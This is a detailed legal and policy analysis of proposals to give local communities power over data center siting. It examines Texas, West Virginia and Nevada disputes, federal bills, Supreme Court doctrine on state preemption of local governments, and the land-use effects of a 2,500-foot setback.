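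Even so, a year's delay can harm a project. RCM Hill said the moratorium would keep it out of "Batch Zero", a process in which the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, studies large new electricity users as a group. It also said several potential tenants were thinking of backing out.

The commissioners repealed the moratorium on June 4, eight days after RCM Hill sued. Jim Holcomb, one of the three officials named in the suit, cited the county's legal "exposure" when he voted for repeal. The company later dropped the suit, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 toward the company's attorney fees, according to KXXV's *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U-turn by Hill County*. County Judge Shane Brassell, the county's chief executive, said the county had at least learned of several projects through the lawsuit.

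In place of the moratorium, the commissioners adopted a checklist for major industrial developments. Developers must estimate a project's water use, traffic, noise and economic effects, and notify nearby residents and local media. The checklist can slow a project or make it more expensive, but does not formally block it.

No judge ruled on RCM Hill's claims. The law firm K&L Gates says in *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) that the quick repeal appears to confirm that Texas counties lack broad authority to halt projects. A small county facing a $100 million claim might have given up even with a good defense, so the repeal is weak evidence by itself. But the county's attorney had doubted the moratorium from the start, and K&L Gates questions whether the county has authority even for its checklist.

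Hood County, also in Texas, considered a moratorium too, but dropped it after state senator Paul Bettencourt asked the attorney general whether counties could adopt one. The county has since used its permit rules to resist the Comanche Circle project. In October 2026, its commissioners unanimously denied an appeal by the developer, Sailfish, over permit applications (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County rejects Comanche Circle data center settlement, permit appeal*).

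The commissioners also voted 3 to 1 that day against a settlement that would have cut the project's area in the county from about 2,523 acres to 1,375. Sailfish had also offered commitments on setbacks, cooling, lighting and road repairs, and had warned that a refusal could lead to a lawsuit and a larger project with fewer restrictions. Kevin Andrews, the commissioner who voted for the settlement, pointed out that it included "concessions that we can't regulate". A county with so little authority can get such terms only if the developer agrees to them.

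### San Marcos, Texas

San Marcos, a city between Austin and San Antonio, went further than Hill County but had a firmer legal basis. On June 16, 2026, its council voted 4 to 3 to define data centers in the zoning code and bar them throughout the city. No data center proposals were pending there, according to The Real Deal's *San Marcos banned data centers. Can the ban survive imminent legal challenges?* (2026).

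Texas cities have zoning powers that counties lack, and San Marcos is one of 352 "home-rule" cities, which have broad authority to govern themselves. Ma (2026) reported in *San Marcos ban data centers, testing its local control* that land-use experts therefore gave the city's data center ban a better chance in court than a county moratorium. Robert Paterson, who teaches land-use planning at the University of Texas at Austin, thought courts could uphold the ban if it fits the city's comprehensive plan, the long-term policy on which it bases its zoning.

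The absence of a pending project also helps the city. RCM Hill could point to 16 months of work and a contract for land, while a developer who arrives in San Marcos now would know about the ban before spending anything. But the ban has no end date and covers the whole city, so a claim that it excludes a lawful use would be stronger than the same claim against a one-year pause.

Bettencourt similarly objected that a city cannot use zoning to ban something everywhere, and he promised a challenge under two state laws that limit local power, according to Ma's report as quoted in Off the Kuff's *San Marcos bans data center construction*. The ban was still in place in August, when some city officials expected a lawsuit, according to KERA News' *Austin-area residents are pushing for data center bans* (2026). No court ruling on the ban had been reported by early December.

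The ban also cannot apply outside the city limits. Developers have proposed at least two data centers in unincorporated parts of Hays County, which surrounds most of San Marcos. The county's commissioners passed a resolution for a pause, but it is not binding.

### What Khanna's text leaves open

Khanna did not specify which local government would decide whether to reject a data center. Speaking to The Philadelphia Inquirer about proposals in King of Prussia and Conshohocken, he said that developers "can't ride roughshod over" what Delaware County or Montgomery County wants. But in Pennsylvania, a township or borough with its own zoning code makes these decisions and does not have to follow the county's preference.

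If Congress meant for voters to decide, it might have to override state law. In Taylor, Texas, more than 1,400 people signed a petition for a temporary ban, which organizers wanted the council to adopt or put on the ballot. The council did neither because, in the city's view, Texas law does not allow zoning by popular vote. Organizers then asked a state appeals court to order a public vote, and the court had not acted by mid-August.

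Lawmakers in Ohio and Illinois have proposed specific rules for referendums on data centers. Ohio's House Bill 983 would require voter approval before a large data center is built or expanded, according to the Ohio House of Representatives. The Voice's *Rep. Davis bill to create guardrails around new data centers* reported that House Bill 5755 in Illinois would require notice and a hearing, but would hold a referendum only if enough residents signed a petition. The Illinois approach would spare a town the cost of an election on a project that few people oppose.

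The size of the required majority could change the result. The Sagamon County permit received 63% of the votes cast and the San Marcos ban 57%, so neither would have passed under a two-thirds rule. A tied vote stops a project if it needs majority approval, but lets it go ahead if opponents need a majority to reject it. A model zoning law from the 1920s, which many states copied, requires three-quarters of a council to approve a rezoning if owners of 20% of certain nearby land object.

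Khanna also did not say whether a community would have to give reasons for rejecting a data center. If it would, the right he proposes would closely resemble today's special-use permit, and a developer could still ask a judge to review the evidence. A right to refuse without reasons would be a much bigger change. Congress might be able to override state rules such as Pennsylvania's protection for lawful uses, but no statute can remove the constitutional guarantees of due process and compensation. A town that used this right to stop a half-built data center might have to compensate the developer.

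The word "proposed" suggests that Khanna did not intend the right to cover operating data centers. It is less clear whether a project with a permit is still "proposed" before construction begins. Under current law, a local government can usually revoke a special-use permit if the operator breaks its conditions, but not simply because a new council dislikes the project. Khanna's text has no rule on how soon a rejected developer could apply again.

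### Two bills in Congress

Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the Local Control Protection Act (H.R. 9262) on June 11, 2026. It would stop developers from suing in federal court over a local government's denial of a data center if officials based the denial on documented findings about matters such as public health, water, infrastructure or community character. It would also forbid federal agencies to approve permits for a data center while its developer is challenging a zoning denial in any court, according to *Bresnahan Introduces Bill to Keep Data Center Decisions in Local Hands* (2026), from his office. Developers who want federal tax incentives would have to sign a community benefit agreement.

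Bresnahan's bill is more precise than Khanna's second right. According to PRIA's summary, *Local Control Protection Act*, the bill covers projects that use at least 20 megawatts and protects a denial only if the local body voted on the record and issued written findings.

Bresnahan's bill would ban federal lawsuits but leave state courts open, and developers already bring most zoning appeals there. The ban would mainly affect constitutional claims. Until 2019, an owner who accused a local government of taking property generally had to seek compensation through state procedures before suing in federal court. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in a case against Scott Township, Pennsylvania. The bill would largely send data center developers back to state court.

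The rule on federal permits could have more effect, because it applies even when a developer sues in state court. A developer who needed a federal permit to fill wetlands, for example, might have to choose between the lawsuit and the permit. That would serve Bresnahan's stated aim of discouraging attempts to intimidate small towns. But the rule would also penalize a developer with a valid complaint, such as that a council broke its own rules. It would not deter a developer who needed no federal permit.

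The bill probably would not have protected Hill County. RCM Hill was challenging a general moratorium, not a denial of its project that the county had voted on after a hearing and explained in written findings. The bill also would not give a county zoning authority that its state had withheld. It had one cosponsor, Representative Thomas Kean Jr. of New Jersey, and Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* gave it and similar bills only a slim chance of passing.

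To help communities evaluate projects, Representatives Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, and Nick Begich, an Alaska Republican, introduced the Data Center Community Empowerment Act on November 18, 2026, with one more member from each party. It is the House version of a bill by Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat.

Under the Senate bill, the Department of Energy would advise state, local and tribal governments on a data center's likely electricity demand, water use, economic effects and tax revenue. It would also publish a plain-language toolkit for officials without technical training. The department could not recommend for or against a project, and local officials would still make the final decision, according to KSL's *Utah senator proposes bills on data center transparency*.

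The bill could make it easier for local governments to use their existing power to reject a data center, but it would not give them a new one. A small town that refuses a special-use permit needs evidence that will persuade a judge, and often only the developer has engineers working on the project. An independent estimate of water demand could support a refusal, or show residents that their fears about a project were exaggerated.

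## Keeping states and federal agencies from overruling local decisions

Khanna's third right would preserve the authority of counties and municipalities to ban or regulate data centers "without being preempted or overruled by the State". Otherwise, a state legislature can take away the power a county used to refuse a data center, even if the county followed every procedure and won in court. The third right is legally the most ambitious of the ten because it would reverse the usual relationship between a state and its local governments.

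### Why a state can overrule its own counties

The US Constitution divides power between the federal government and the states but does not mention cities or counties, which the states create. In 1906 Pennsylvania's legislature let Pittsburgh absorb the neighboring city of Allegheny if a majority of the two cities' voters, counted together, approved. Most voters in Allegheny opposed the merger, but Pittsburgh's larger electorate outvoted them. The Supreme Court upheld the merger in *Hunter v. Pittsburgh* (1907), holding that a state may enlarge, shrink or abolish a city, or withdraw its powers, without the residents' consent. That rule still applies, with some limits set by state constitutions and individual rights.

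States differ in how much power they give local governments. Under Dillon's Rule, which the Iowa judge John F. Dillon set out in 1868, a local government has only the powers that the state expressly grants, powers fairly implied by that grant, and powers essential to the local government's purposes. If it is unclear whether a local government has a power, courts rule that it does not. Under home rule, the state constitution or a statute gives a city or county general authority over its own affairs, so it does not need specific permission for each ordinance.

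Home rule mostly helps a city act without waiting for the state's permission. In many states, the legislature can still override the city afterward.

### West Virginia's HB 2014

West Virginia's House Bill 2014, which Governor Patrick Morrisey signed on April 30, 2025, shows how completely a state can withdraw local authority. It states that the legislature intends "to occupy the whole field" of creating and regulating certified "high impact data centers" and microgrids, small power networks that can run separately from the main grid. To qualify as high impact, a data center's computers must have a load of at least 90 megawatts, according to the State of West Virginia's *High Impact Data Center Program* (2025).

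The West Virginia statute *Authority to assist certified microgrid district projects* exempts these projects from county and municipal rules on zoning, noise, lighting, scenic views and land use. Local governments also cannot require building permits or licenses, or carry out inspections. They can still collect certain taxes and service fees, and the projects must follow the state building code.

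The exemption covers only projects that the state's Secretary of Commerce has certified, but the secretary can certify a project at any stage of development or operation. A county could therefore lose its authority over a data center already under construction.

In the House debate, Delegate Evan Hansen, a Democrat, proposed an amendment to restore local oversight. He said it was "purely about local control", not about whether members liked microgrids. Delegate Clay Riley, a Republican, answered that large data centers affect the whole state, so one town or county should not be able to block the investment and jobs. The House rejected the amendment and passed the bill 88 to 12 (Insurance Journal, 2025).

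Riley's argument has some force, since a data center's benefits can reach people who have no vote in the host county. But HB 2014 also reduced the host's share of the benefits. The state puts half of the property tax on the value a data center adds to its site toward cutting the state income tax, and gives the host county 30%. *Five Ways HB 2014 Harms Communities, Local Governments, and Schools* (Allen, Bastress and O'Leary, 2025) calculates that a hypothetical $2 billion data center in Tucker County would bring local bodies about $4.7 million a year instead of $15.5 million. State school aid would replace much, but not all, of what the schools lost.

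The three critics, one of them an emeritus law professor, argue that the tax provisions violate the state constitution. Even if a court agreed, the ruling would not by itself restore counties' zoning powers.

### Ridgeline in Tucker County

Tucker County is mountainous and depends heavily on tourism. In March 2025 a resident, Pamela Moe, noticed a legal notice in the local paper about an air permit for a gas-fired power plant. The applicant, Fundamental Data, was planning a data center campus called Ridgeline near Davis and Thomas. The mayor of Davis, Al Tomson, had not heard of it. The company had filed its permit application on March 18, hours after the governor urged lawmakers to pass HB 2014. The bill had passed by the time residents held their first large meeting on April 13.

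The state's environmental regulators held their own meeting at the end of June. Their engineers explained that they could consider air quality but not noise, light, water or zoning. When one of them suggested that residents take those concerns to local officials, someone shouted that the officials had "been cut out of the process".

The state approved the air permit, and opponents appealed. *ICA dismisses two Tucker Co. data center environmental cases* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that the state's Intermediate Court of Appeals dismissed two appeals over the permit in August 2026. The court dismissed them on jurisdictional grounds, so it did not settle whether regulators had assessed the pollution properly. *Plans for a data center threaten scenic wilderness and dark skies* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that the opponents plan to go to the state's supreme court. The first part of Ridgeline would be a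 power plant of about 785 megawatts, and the full project could eventually cover 10,000 acres.

Aton and Tomich (2026) reported in *Capital control* that Fundamental Data gave the lack of local zoning and permitting as a major reason for choosing West Virginia. That supports both Morrisey's claim that the law would attract developers and the opponents' complaint about what kind of developer it would attract.

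Khanna's third right would not automatically stop the Ridgeline project in Tucker County, West Virginia. If Congress enacted the right, the county could use whatever zoning authority it had, but it would still need an ordinance that covered the site. Many rural counties in the state have no countywide zoning. The county would also have to act before the developer acquired a vested right to build.

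The word "preserve" is also a problem because West Virginia has already withdrawn this authority. A federal law that protected only the powers counties hold when it takes effect would not undo HB 2014. Congress would have to restore the earlier powers or protect those that counties held on a date before 2025. Neither option would help most Texas counties, which have never had general zoning authority.

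### Other states

In May 2026, the three commissioners of Box Elder County, Utah, voted to let a special state agency, the Military Installation Development Authority, create a project area for the O'Leary campus near the Great Salt Lake. This lets the project bypass county zoning, according to Utah Public Radio's *After data center controversy, the Box Elder County Commission gets two* (2026). Two of the three commissioners lost their primaries in June. One of them, Lee Perry, blamed the data center vote and said afterward that the state was "forcing it down our throat".

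It is unclear whether the third right would cover Box Elder County. The commissioners agreed, so on paper the state did not overrule them. A law that forbids only open preemption would still let a state pressure a county into consenting, for example by threatening to withhold road money.

Florida took the opposite approach. Senate Bill 484, from the 2026 session, affirms that local governments keep their existing planning and land-development authority over very large electricity users, which would include many data centers. But a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, and Florida's lawmakers have in recent years overridden local rules on gas stations, electric-vehicle charging and heat protection for outdoor workers.

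Pennsylvania's constitution gives local governments some protection. Act 13, a 2012 law, required municipalities to allow gas drilling in every zoning district, including residential ones. The state's supreme court struck down that requirement in *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth* (2013). Three of the four justices in the majority relied on the constitution's guarantee of clean air, pure water and a preserved environment. A law that forced data centers into residential zones would probably face the same challenge, though a law that opened only industrial zones to them would be easier to defend.

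One recent proposal in Pennsylvania is a model data center ordinance that municipalities could choose whether to adopt. Governor Josh Shapiro's 2025 energy plan included a state board to approve sites for large energy projects. If a data center came with its own power plant, a township might still decide on the data center but lose control of the plant to the board.

Both parties preempt local governments when it serves their goals. Michigan Democrats limited townships' power to block wind and solar farms in 2023, and nearly 80 townships went to court over how the state carried out the law. Khanna's third right covers only data centers, so a Michigan township that could refuse a data center might still have to accept a solar farm that powers one elsewhere.

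Other states may hesitate to follow West Virginia now that voters have turned strongly against data centers. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that state preemption has helped housing developers but is unlikely to help data centers because they are so unpopular. If so, the third right would mainly matter in states whose leaders badly want the investment.

### Could Congress protect a county from its state?

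The case that Congress could enact the third right depends on four premises:

1. Congress has the power to regulate the construction of data centers.
2. A valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law.
3. Congress can use its power to protect local governments from their own state, if it says so clearly enough.
4. Congress can do this without giving the state legislature an order.

Congress's power to regulate construction is the easiest to establish. The Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, including economic activity within one state that substantially affects the national market. A large data center serves customers across the country and usually draws power from an interstate grid. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld federal rules for strip mines over Virginia's objection that they interfered with local land use. The same reasoning would support a federal law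 on where companies may build data centers. It gives weaker support to a law that divides power between a state legislature and a county, because dividing that power is not itself an economic activity.

The second premise is settled. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides state law.

The third premise requires clear language because courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress meant to interfere in how a state governs itself. In *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), Missouri judges argued that a federal ban on age discrimination protected them from the state's mandatory retirement age of 70. The Supreme Court disagreed because Congress had not made it unmistakably clear that the ban covered state judges.

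*Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004) is even closer to Khanna's proposal. A federal law prohibited states from barring "any entity" from providing telecommunications services, but Missouri barred its own cities from doing so. The cities argued that they counted as entities. The Court ruled for Missouri, reasoning that freeing a city from a state ban would not give it the legal authority or the money to run a phone company, and that the results would vary from state to state. A state that had once given its cities such a power might also never be able to take it back. A federal court of appeals relied on *Nixon* in 2016 when it stopped the Federal Communications Commission from overriding Tennessee's and North Carolina's limits on city-owned internet services.

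*Nixon* leaves room for Congress to protect a city from its state, but not with general words alone. Khanna's text would meet this standard better than the telecommunications law because it mentions counties, municipalities and the state.

But naming the state makes the fourth premise harder to satisfy. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize sports betting. The Court said that Congress may regulate people and businesses but may not tell a state legislature which laws to pass or refrain from passing. Federal law can displace state law only if it imposes duties or confers rights on private actors. A statute declaring that no state may preempt a county's data center rules would closely resemble the sports-betting law.

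A bill therefore has to state its effect on state law clearly enough to satisfy *Gregory* and *Nixon*, without giving states the kind of order that *Murphy* forbids.

### Wording that might work

The most promising solution is to regulate the developer. Congress could prohibit anyone from building a data center of 20 megawatts or more where the local government has banned it or refused approval, even if state law exempts the project. West Virginia could keep HB 2014, but Fundamental Data would break federal law if it built Ridgeline despite a county ban.

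Congress has made federal duties depend on other governments' rules before. In 1917, the Supreme Court upheld a federal law against shipping liquor into a state in violation of that state's laws. The county would also have to remain free to do nothing, because Congress cannot make local officials run a federal program.

This wording is untested in several respects. The liquor law reinforced the states' own rules, while this one would enforce a county's rule against the state's wishes. Courts might treat the duty on developers as a disguised order to the state legislature, although *Murphy* accepted that Congress may displace state law by regulating private companies. A state that had stripped its counties of zoning power could also argue that their refusals were legally void, so federal law had nothing to enforce.

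In 1958, the Supreme Court ruled for Tacoma, Washington, in a dispute of that kind. The city had a federal license to build a dam, but the state argued that a city had no power to take a state fish hatchery. The Court ruled for Tacoma mainly because an earlier judgment had already settled the question, so the case gives Congress only limited support.

Even if a law survived these challenges, the state would keep its powers under *Hunter*. It could redraw a county's boundaries, or transfer the site to a special district and call that district the local government. A careful bill would specify which local government's decision counts and fix that choice when the developer applies.

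Federal funding is a safer way to protect local decisions. The federal government pays counties that contain federal land, which they cannot tax, and lets them spend the payments on any governmental purpose. South Dakota tried to make its counties divide this money the way they divided their own tax revenue, which would have sent a large share to schools. In *Lawrence County v. Lead-Deadwood School District* (1985), the Supreme Court sided with the county because Congress had intended to let local governments decide how to spend the money.

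Congress could similarly give counties money to review data center proposals and forbid states to redirect it, but a state might still be able to override a county that rejected a proposal. To discourage that, Congress could offer energy grants to states that respect local decisions. The condition would have to be clear and related to the grant. The grant also could not be so large that states had no real choice but to accept it, so West Virginia could decline the money and keep its law.

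Congress could also deny a federal tax break to any data center built against a local government's decision. Such a law would apply to the company and require nothing of the state, so it would raise fewer constitutional doubts. But a rich enough developer could give up the tax break and build anyway.

Legal scholars disagree about how far Congress can go to protect local decisions from states. Roderick Hills argued in *Dissecting the State* (1999) that federal law can often free state and local officials from their legislature's control when they accept and spend federal money. Nestor Davidson's *Cooperative Localism* (2007) defended the federal government's long practice of working directly with cities and questioned whether states have complete control over them. Both works predate *Murphy*, which made a direct ban on state preemption harder to defend. Richard Briffault's *Our Localism*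 (1990) raised a different concern, that wealthy suburbs often use local autonomy to protect their advantages. None of these works deals with data centers, and no court appears to have ruled on a federal law that protects local zoning from the state.

### The missing federal protection

The third right mentions only "the State", so a federal agency could override a county's refusal without violating it, and Congress could do the same nationwide by law. Leaving out the federal government fits Khanna's stated aim, since Common Dreams quoted him as wanting to stop data centers from being "shoved down their throats by state governments". The second right, to "reject any proposed data center", is not limited to the State and could cover federal projects, but a bill would have to make that explicit.

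In 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state and local regulation of AI models and systems, but the Senate removed the moratorium. Center for American Progress Action, an advocacy group, says it would have covered local restrictions on AI data centers. That reading is debatable, because a zoning code regulates a building rather than the AI system inside it, but developers would have argued for it.

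### Boulder City, Nevada

Boulder City, near Las Vegas, shows how a developer can use federal land to get around a local refusal. Townsite Solar 2, owned by a Houston hedge fund, had permission from the federal Bureau of Land Management (BLM) to build a solar plant with battery storage on public land. In 2025 it proposed a data center there and another on nearby city-owned land.

In May 2026, Boulder City's planning commission recommended rejecting a proposed data center site in the city. In June the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) approved a site on federal land, and the developer soon withdrew its application to the city, according to *Developer withdraws Boulder City data center, signals move to federal land* (Solis, 2026). The BLM announced in *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* that the project covers 88.5 acres and supports federal efforts to speed up data center permits.

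The federal site is inside the city limits, in a zone where the city does not permit data centers. Mayor Joe Hardy said the BLM had not contacted the city before approving the project. Boise State Public Radio's *This city said no to data centers, but the feds approved* (2026) describes the city's appeal, which argued that the data center would need three times as much electricity as the whole city and would connect to the same substation.

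The BLM had not done a new environmental assessment because it considered the data center "essentially like" the solar plant. In September the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a review panel in the BLM's parent department, halted the project while it considered the appeals. Judge David Gunter wrote that the opponents would "likely prevail" in their demand for new environmental studies and public input, according to KUNC's *In Nevada, a data center planned on public land is temporarily* (2026). The board found the two projects "fundamentally dissimilar", according to KTNV's *First data center proposed on US public land sparks a small-town fight*.

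The BLM then asked the board to set the approval aside so that it could review the application again. Boulder City had wanted the approval gone, but it objected to the request, which did not commit the BLM to a new assessment or a role for the city and would lift the halt if granted, according to KTNV's *Bureau of Land Management asks court to revisit Boulder City data center* (2026). The approval was set aside in October anyway, and the project remains under review. In November nearly 71% of the city's voters opposed allowing data centers in a large area of city-owned land, according to KVNF's *Trump Administration Pushes Data Centers on Public Land* (2026), but that vote does not bind the BLM.

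Boulder City has therefore won a better procedure, at least for now, but it still cannot veto the data center. The board objected that the BLM had skipped steps required by environmental law. If the BLM takes those steps, it may be able to approve the same data center on the same land. Khanna's third right would not help the city, because Nevada has not overruled it.

The city may still have some control over how the company builds. Its attorney, Brittany Walker, said that it could regulate the land under the data center, according to The Nevada Independent. In 1987, the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit from a company mining in a national forest. The Court assumed that the state could not decide how federal land should be used, but held that it could limit environmental damage there. By that reasoning, Boulder City probably cannot use zoning to block the data center,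 though Nevada might be able to enforce pollution limits on it.

More disputes of this kind are likely. The Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, has mapped at least 17 pending requests to put data centers on BLM land in six western states, according to KTNV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules*.

### What Trump's executive orders do

The BLM relied on *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an order President Trump signed in July 2025. It directs agencies to speed up environmental reviews and offer federal sites for large data centers. MultiState, a policy-tracking company, explains that the order does not override state permits or local zoning on private land.

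A second order, from December 2025, creates a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directs the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones (Federal Register, 2025). States whose laws are identified as onerous would lose access to some federal broadband money. The order also directs Trump's advisers to draft a law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. The draft may not propose preempting lawful state rules on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", except through permitting reforms that apply generally.

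That exception limits only the draft law, although the law firm Pillsbury describes it as if it also covered the order's other measures. The task force could in principle sue over a state's data center rules, but an ordinary zoning ordinance would be an unusual example of an AI law. The order does not cancel any state or local rule by itself. The recommendations that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026 would also leave states their zoning authority over AI infrastructure.

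Some supporters of data centers want Trump to go further. After the midterms, Overcash (2026) argued in *How Trump can fight data center bans* that the president already has the legal tools to override state moratoriums. But a president cannot override state law by order alone. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts comply with an international ruling, because neither the Constitution nor an act of Congress gave him that power. Trump would need a statute authorizing him to override data center bans, and the July 2025 order did not cite one.

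The administration's more recent suggestions have been milder. In November 2026, a Commerce Department adviser said the department had explored data center guidance that each state could adopt or ignore (Saxena, 2026, *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States*).

### Barrett's bill

Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, addressed federal interference in August 2026 with the *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (Barrett, 2026). Its one operative sentence would prohibit the head of a federal agency from acting to "override, bypass, or displace" state or local authority over land use, zoning, siting or permits for data centers on non-federal land. It would also prohibit agencies from making federal funds for those data centers depend on a state or local government giving up that authority.

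Barrett's bill is much less open to constitutional challenge than Khanna's third right, because Congress can tell federal agencies what to do. But it would change little now, since agencies do not generally claim the power to set aside local zoning for data centers on private land. It would mainly stop a future administration from claiming that power. The bill's funding clause covers only money for data centers, so it would not apply to the broadband funds in the December 2025 order.

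The bill would not have helped Tucker County, where the state overruled local decisions, or Boulder City, where the site is federal. After the Boulder City approval, Representative Dina Titus, a Nevada Democrat, introduced the Public Lands Accountability Act. It would require a new environmental review before agencies could change an existing permit on BLM land to allow a data center, but it would not give the city a veto.

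The table compares the two bills with a law that carried out Khanna's third right as written.

| Situation | Khanna's third right | Barrett's bill | Titus's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state cancels a county's data center ban | Protects the county, if constitutional | No protection | No protection |
| A federal agency tries to set aside local zoning on private land | No protection | Forbids it | No protection |
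| The BLM changes a solar permit to allow a data center | No protection | No protection | Requires a new environmental review |
| Congress overrides local bans nationwide | No protection | No protection | No protection |

Khanna could close part of the gap by adding federal agencies to the third right. But no wording could protect local governments from Congress, because a later Congress can repeal or override any earlier statute.

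## The 2,500-foot distance from homes and schools

Khanna's first right would keep data centers out of residential areas and at least 2,500 feet from homes, schools, hospitals and similar buildings. This minimum distance, known in zoning as a setback, is just under half a mile and would be longer than most that local governments have adopted for data centers.

### A right to ban, or a ban

The resolution describes a right to ban data centers near homes, which leaves the choice to communities, but the press release from Rep. Ro Khanna's office says the resolution calls for a prohibition. Engadget's *Ro Khanna calls for the right to oppose data centers* describes the resolution as offering an "option to ban". That fits the resolution's wording better, since the ban is listed among the things people would have a right to do.

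An optional ban would add little to Khanna's second right, which would already let a community reject any data center. But a council could use it to rule out land near homes before any developer applied, and so avoid a separate dispute over each project.

A federal prohibition would also protect residents whose own council wants the data center. In Independence, Missouri, anyone who lived within 2,500 feet of the site could have invoked it after the city refused to hold a public vote. But a town could not accept a data center 2,000 feet from a house, even if the homeowner supported it.

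In February 2026, a Florida House committee advanced a bill that would prohibit data centers within five miles of schools or residential property unless local governments unanimously approved them (Ritchie, 2026, *Florida House panel advances data center bill despite business opposition*). Congress could adopt the same compromise at 2,500 feet. Developers would then have to win a local vote, and residents would not have to campaign for a ban.

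Congress could also let homeowners waive the distance requirement, as Pennsylvania does with its setback for gas wells. Nearby owners could then ask the developer to pay for their consent. That would answer Khanna's complaint that fracking companies at least offered royalty checks while data center developers offer neighbors nothing. In a suburb, though, a developer might need consent from hundreds of owners, and any one of them could refuse.

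Either version would need a cutoff date. Without one, an opponent could block a proposed data center by building a house next to the site, and a data center that opened in an empty field could become illegal when a subdivision was later built within 2,500 feet of it.

### Where the number came from

Khanna took the 2,500-foot distance from a dispute over fracking, which breaks up underground rock to release gas. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he learned of the demand for that distance in Washington County, Pennsylvania, where he met people who are paid to host gas wells.

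The demand goes back to a Pennsylvania grand jury that spent two years investigating the gas industry. Josh Shapiro, then the state's attorney general and now its governor, released the grand jury's report in June 2020. The first of its eight recommendations was to extend the no-drill zone from 500 feet to 2,500 feet, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *43rd Statewide Grand Jury Finds Pennsylvania Failed To Protect Citizens* (2020). Residents had testified about well water like "black sludge", sick livestock and children who woke at night with nosebleeds.

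Clean Air Council and Environmental Integrity Project's *Petition to Require and Increase Minimum Setbacks* (2024) quotes the jurors' reasoning. They found it "impossible to deny" that people fare worse the closer they live to a large drilling site. They justified the 2,500 feet by the "size and scale" of such a site, and conceded that it was still "only a short stroll" away. They chose the distance because it seemed reasonable, not because measurements showed that the harm stops there.

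The jurors wanted a distance of 5,000 feet from schools and hospitals. Khanna adopted only half that distance, using 2,500 feet for these buildings as well as for homes.

Pennsylvania never adopted either distance. Shapiro made a voluntary deal with one driller, CNX Resources, in 2023, but it increased the distance between the company's wells and homes only from 500 to 600 feet, according to WHYY's *A Pennsylvania fracking report had 8 recommendations*. The Marcellus Shale Coalition, a gas industry group, had objected in *Report relies on anecdotes, decade-old claims* that some of the eight recommendations would amount to an outright ban on development.

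Khanna conceded to the Inquirer that data centers and fracking do not pose the same environmental and health hazards, but said data centers should still be kept away from people who don't want to live beside them. That is a fair argument for some setback, but not a reason to choose 2,500 feet over 1,000 or 4,000. Much of the testimony in Pennsylvania concerned contaminated wells, while the usual complaints about living beside a data center are noise, generator exhaust and construction traffic.

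A long setback also restricts gas drilling and data centers differently. A gas company can drill sideways to reach gas under a house from a site far away. A data center has to fit entirely on land outside the setback, but its developer, unlike a driller, can look for that land in another state.

### How much land the distance rules out

A single house would rule out all the land within 2,500 feet, a circle of about 451 acres. A 500-foot setback would rule out about 18 acres, or 1/25 as much, because the area grows with the square of the distance.

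A data center campus needs even more room, because every part of it must be at least 2,500 feet from any protected building. A square 100-acre campus is about 2,087 feet on each side. A 2,500-foot strip along its four sides adds 479 acres, and the rounded corners add another 451. The developer would therefore have to find about 1,030 acres without a protected building, including the campus, but would not have to buy the 930 acres around it.

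These figures assume the distance runs from the edge of the campus to the wall of the house. Khanna did not say where to measure from. If the distance ran from the data center building, a single-story square building of 250,000 square feet would need only about 571 acres. If it ran to the edge of the homeowner's land, the developer would need more land. Tempe, Arizona, avoids this ambiguity by measuring from the data center building to the residential property line.

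In a suburb, a 2,500-foot setback would come close to banning data centers entirely. Conshohocken, the Philadelphia suburb where Khanna objected to a proposed data center, covers about one square mile, so one house near the middle could rule out data centers in most of the borough. A Pennsylvania borough that adopted such a rule on its own might face a claim that it had illegally excluded a lawful land use.

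Even a farming county might have less room than it appears to on a map. If a square mile of fields had one farmhouse at each corner and no other buildings nearby, a square 100-acre campus in the center, with its sides parallel to the edges of the square mile, would be too close. Its corners would be about 2,260 feet from the houses. The largest square campus that would fit in that position is about 70 acres.

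Developers could easily find 1,030 acres without a house in a desert, but they would also need electricity, cooling and suitable terrain. Janosov (2026), in *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data*, looked for places that resemble the sites of existing hyperscale data centers and did not let a good environment offset poor access to power. He estimated that the contiguous United States could host roughly 24 to 78 gigawatts of hyperscale capacity under present conditions. His method is conservative because developers who build a power plant on site can use land that no one would have chosen before.

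### How close data centers are now

No national count appears to use Khanna's 2,500-foot distance, but studies using other distances suggest that many data centers would not meet his requirement. The best figures come from Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, found that 29% of data center properties were within 200 feet of land zoned for homes and more than 60% were over 500 feet away. JLARC did not count how many of those more distant properties were within 2,500 feet, but the share that would not meet Khanna's requirement is probably well above 29%.

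FFXnow's *Fairfax County leads state in data centers near residential neighborhoods* reports that 70% of data centers in Fairfax County were within 500 feet of residential zones, compared with 34% in Loudoun County, which has more than three times as many data centers.

Jacobson (2026) reported in *Nearly 1,900 U.S. Public Schools Within a Mile of a Data Center* that researchers at Brown University counted 1,878 public schools within a mile of a data center that was operating or approved for construction. A circle with a one-mile radius has about 4.5 times the area of one with a 2,500-foot radius. If the schools were spread evenly within that mile, about 420 would be within Khanna's 2,500-foot distance.

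### What local governments have chosen

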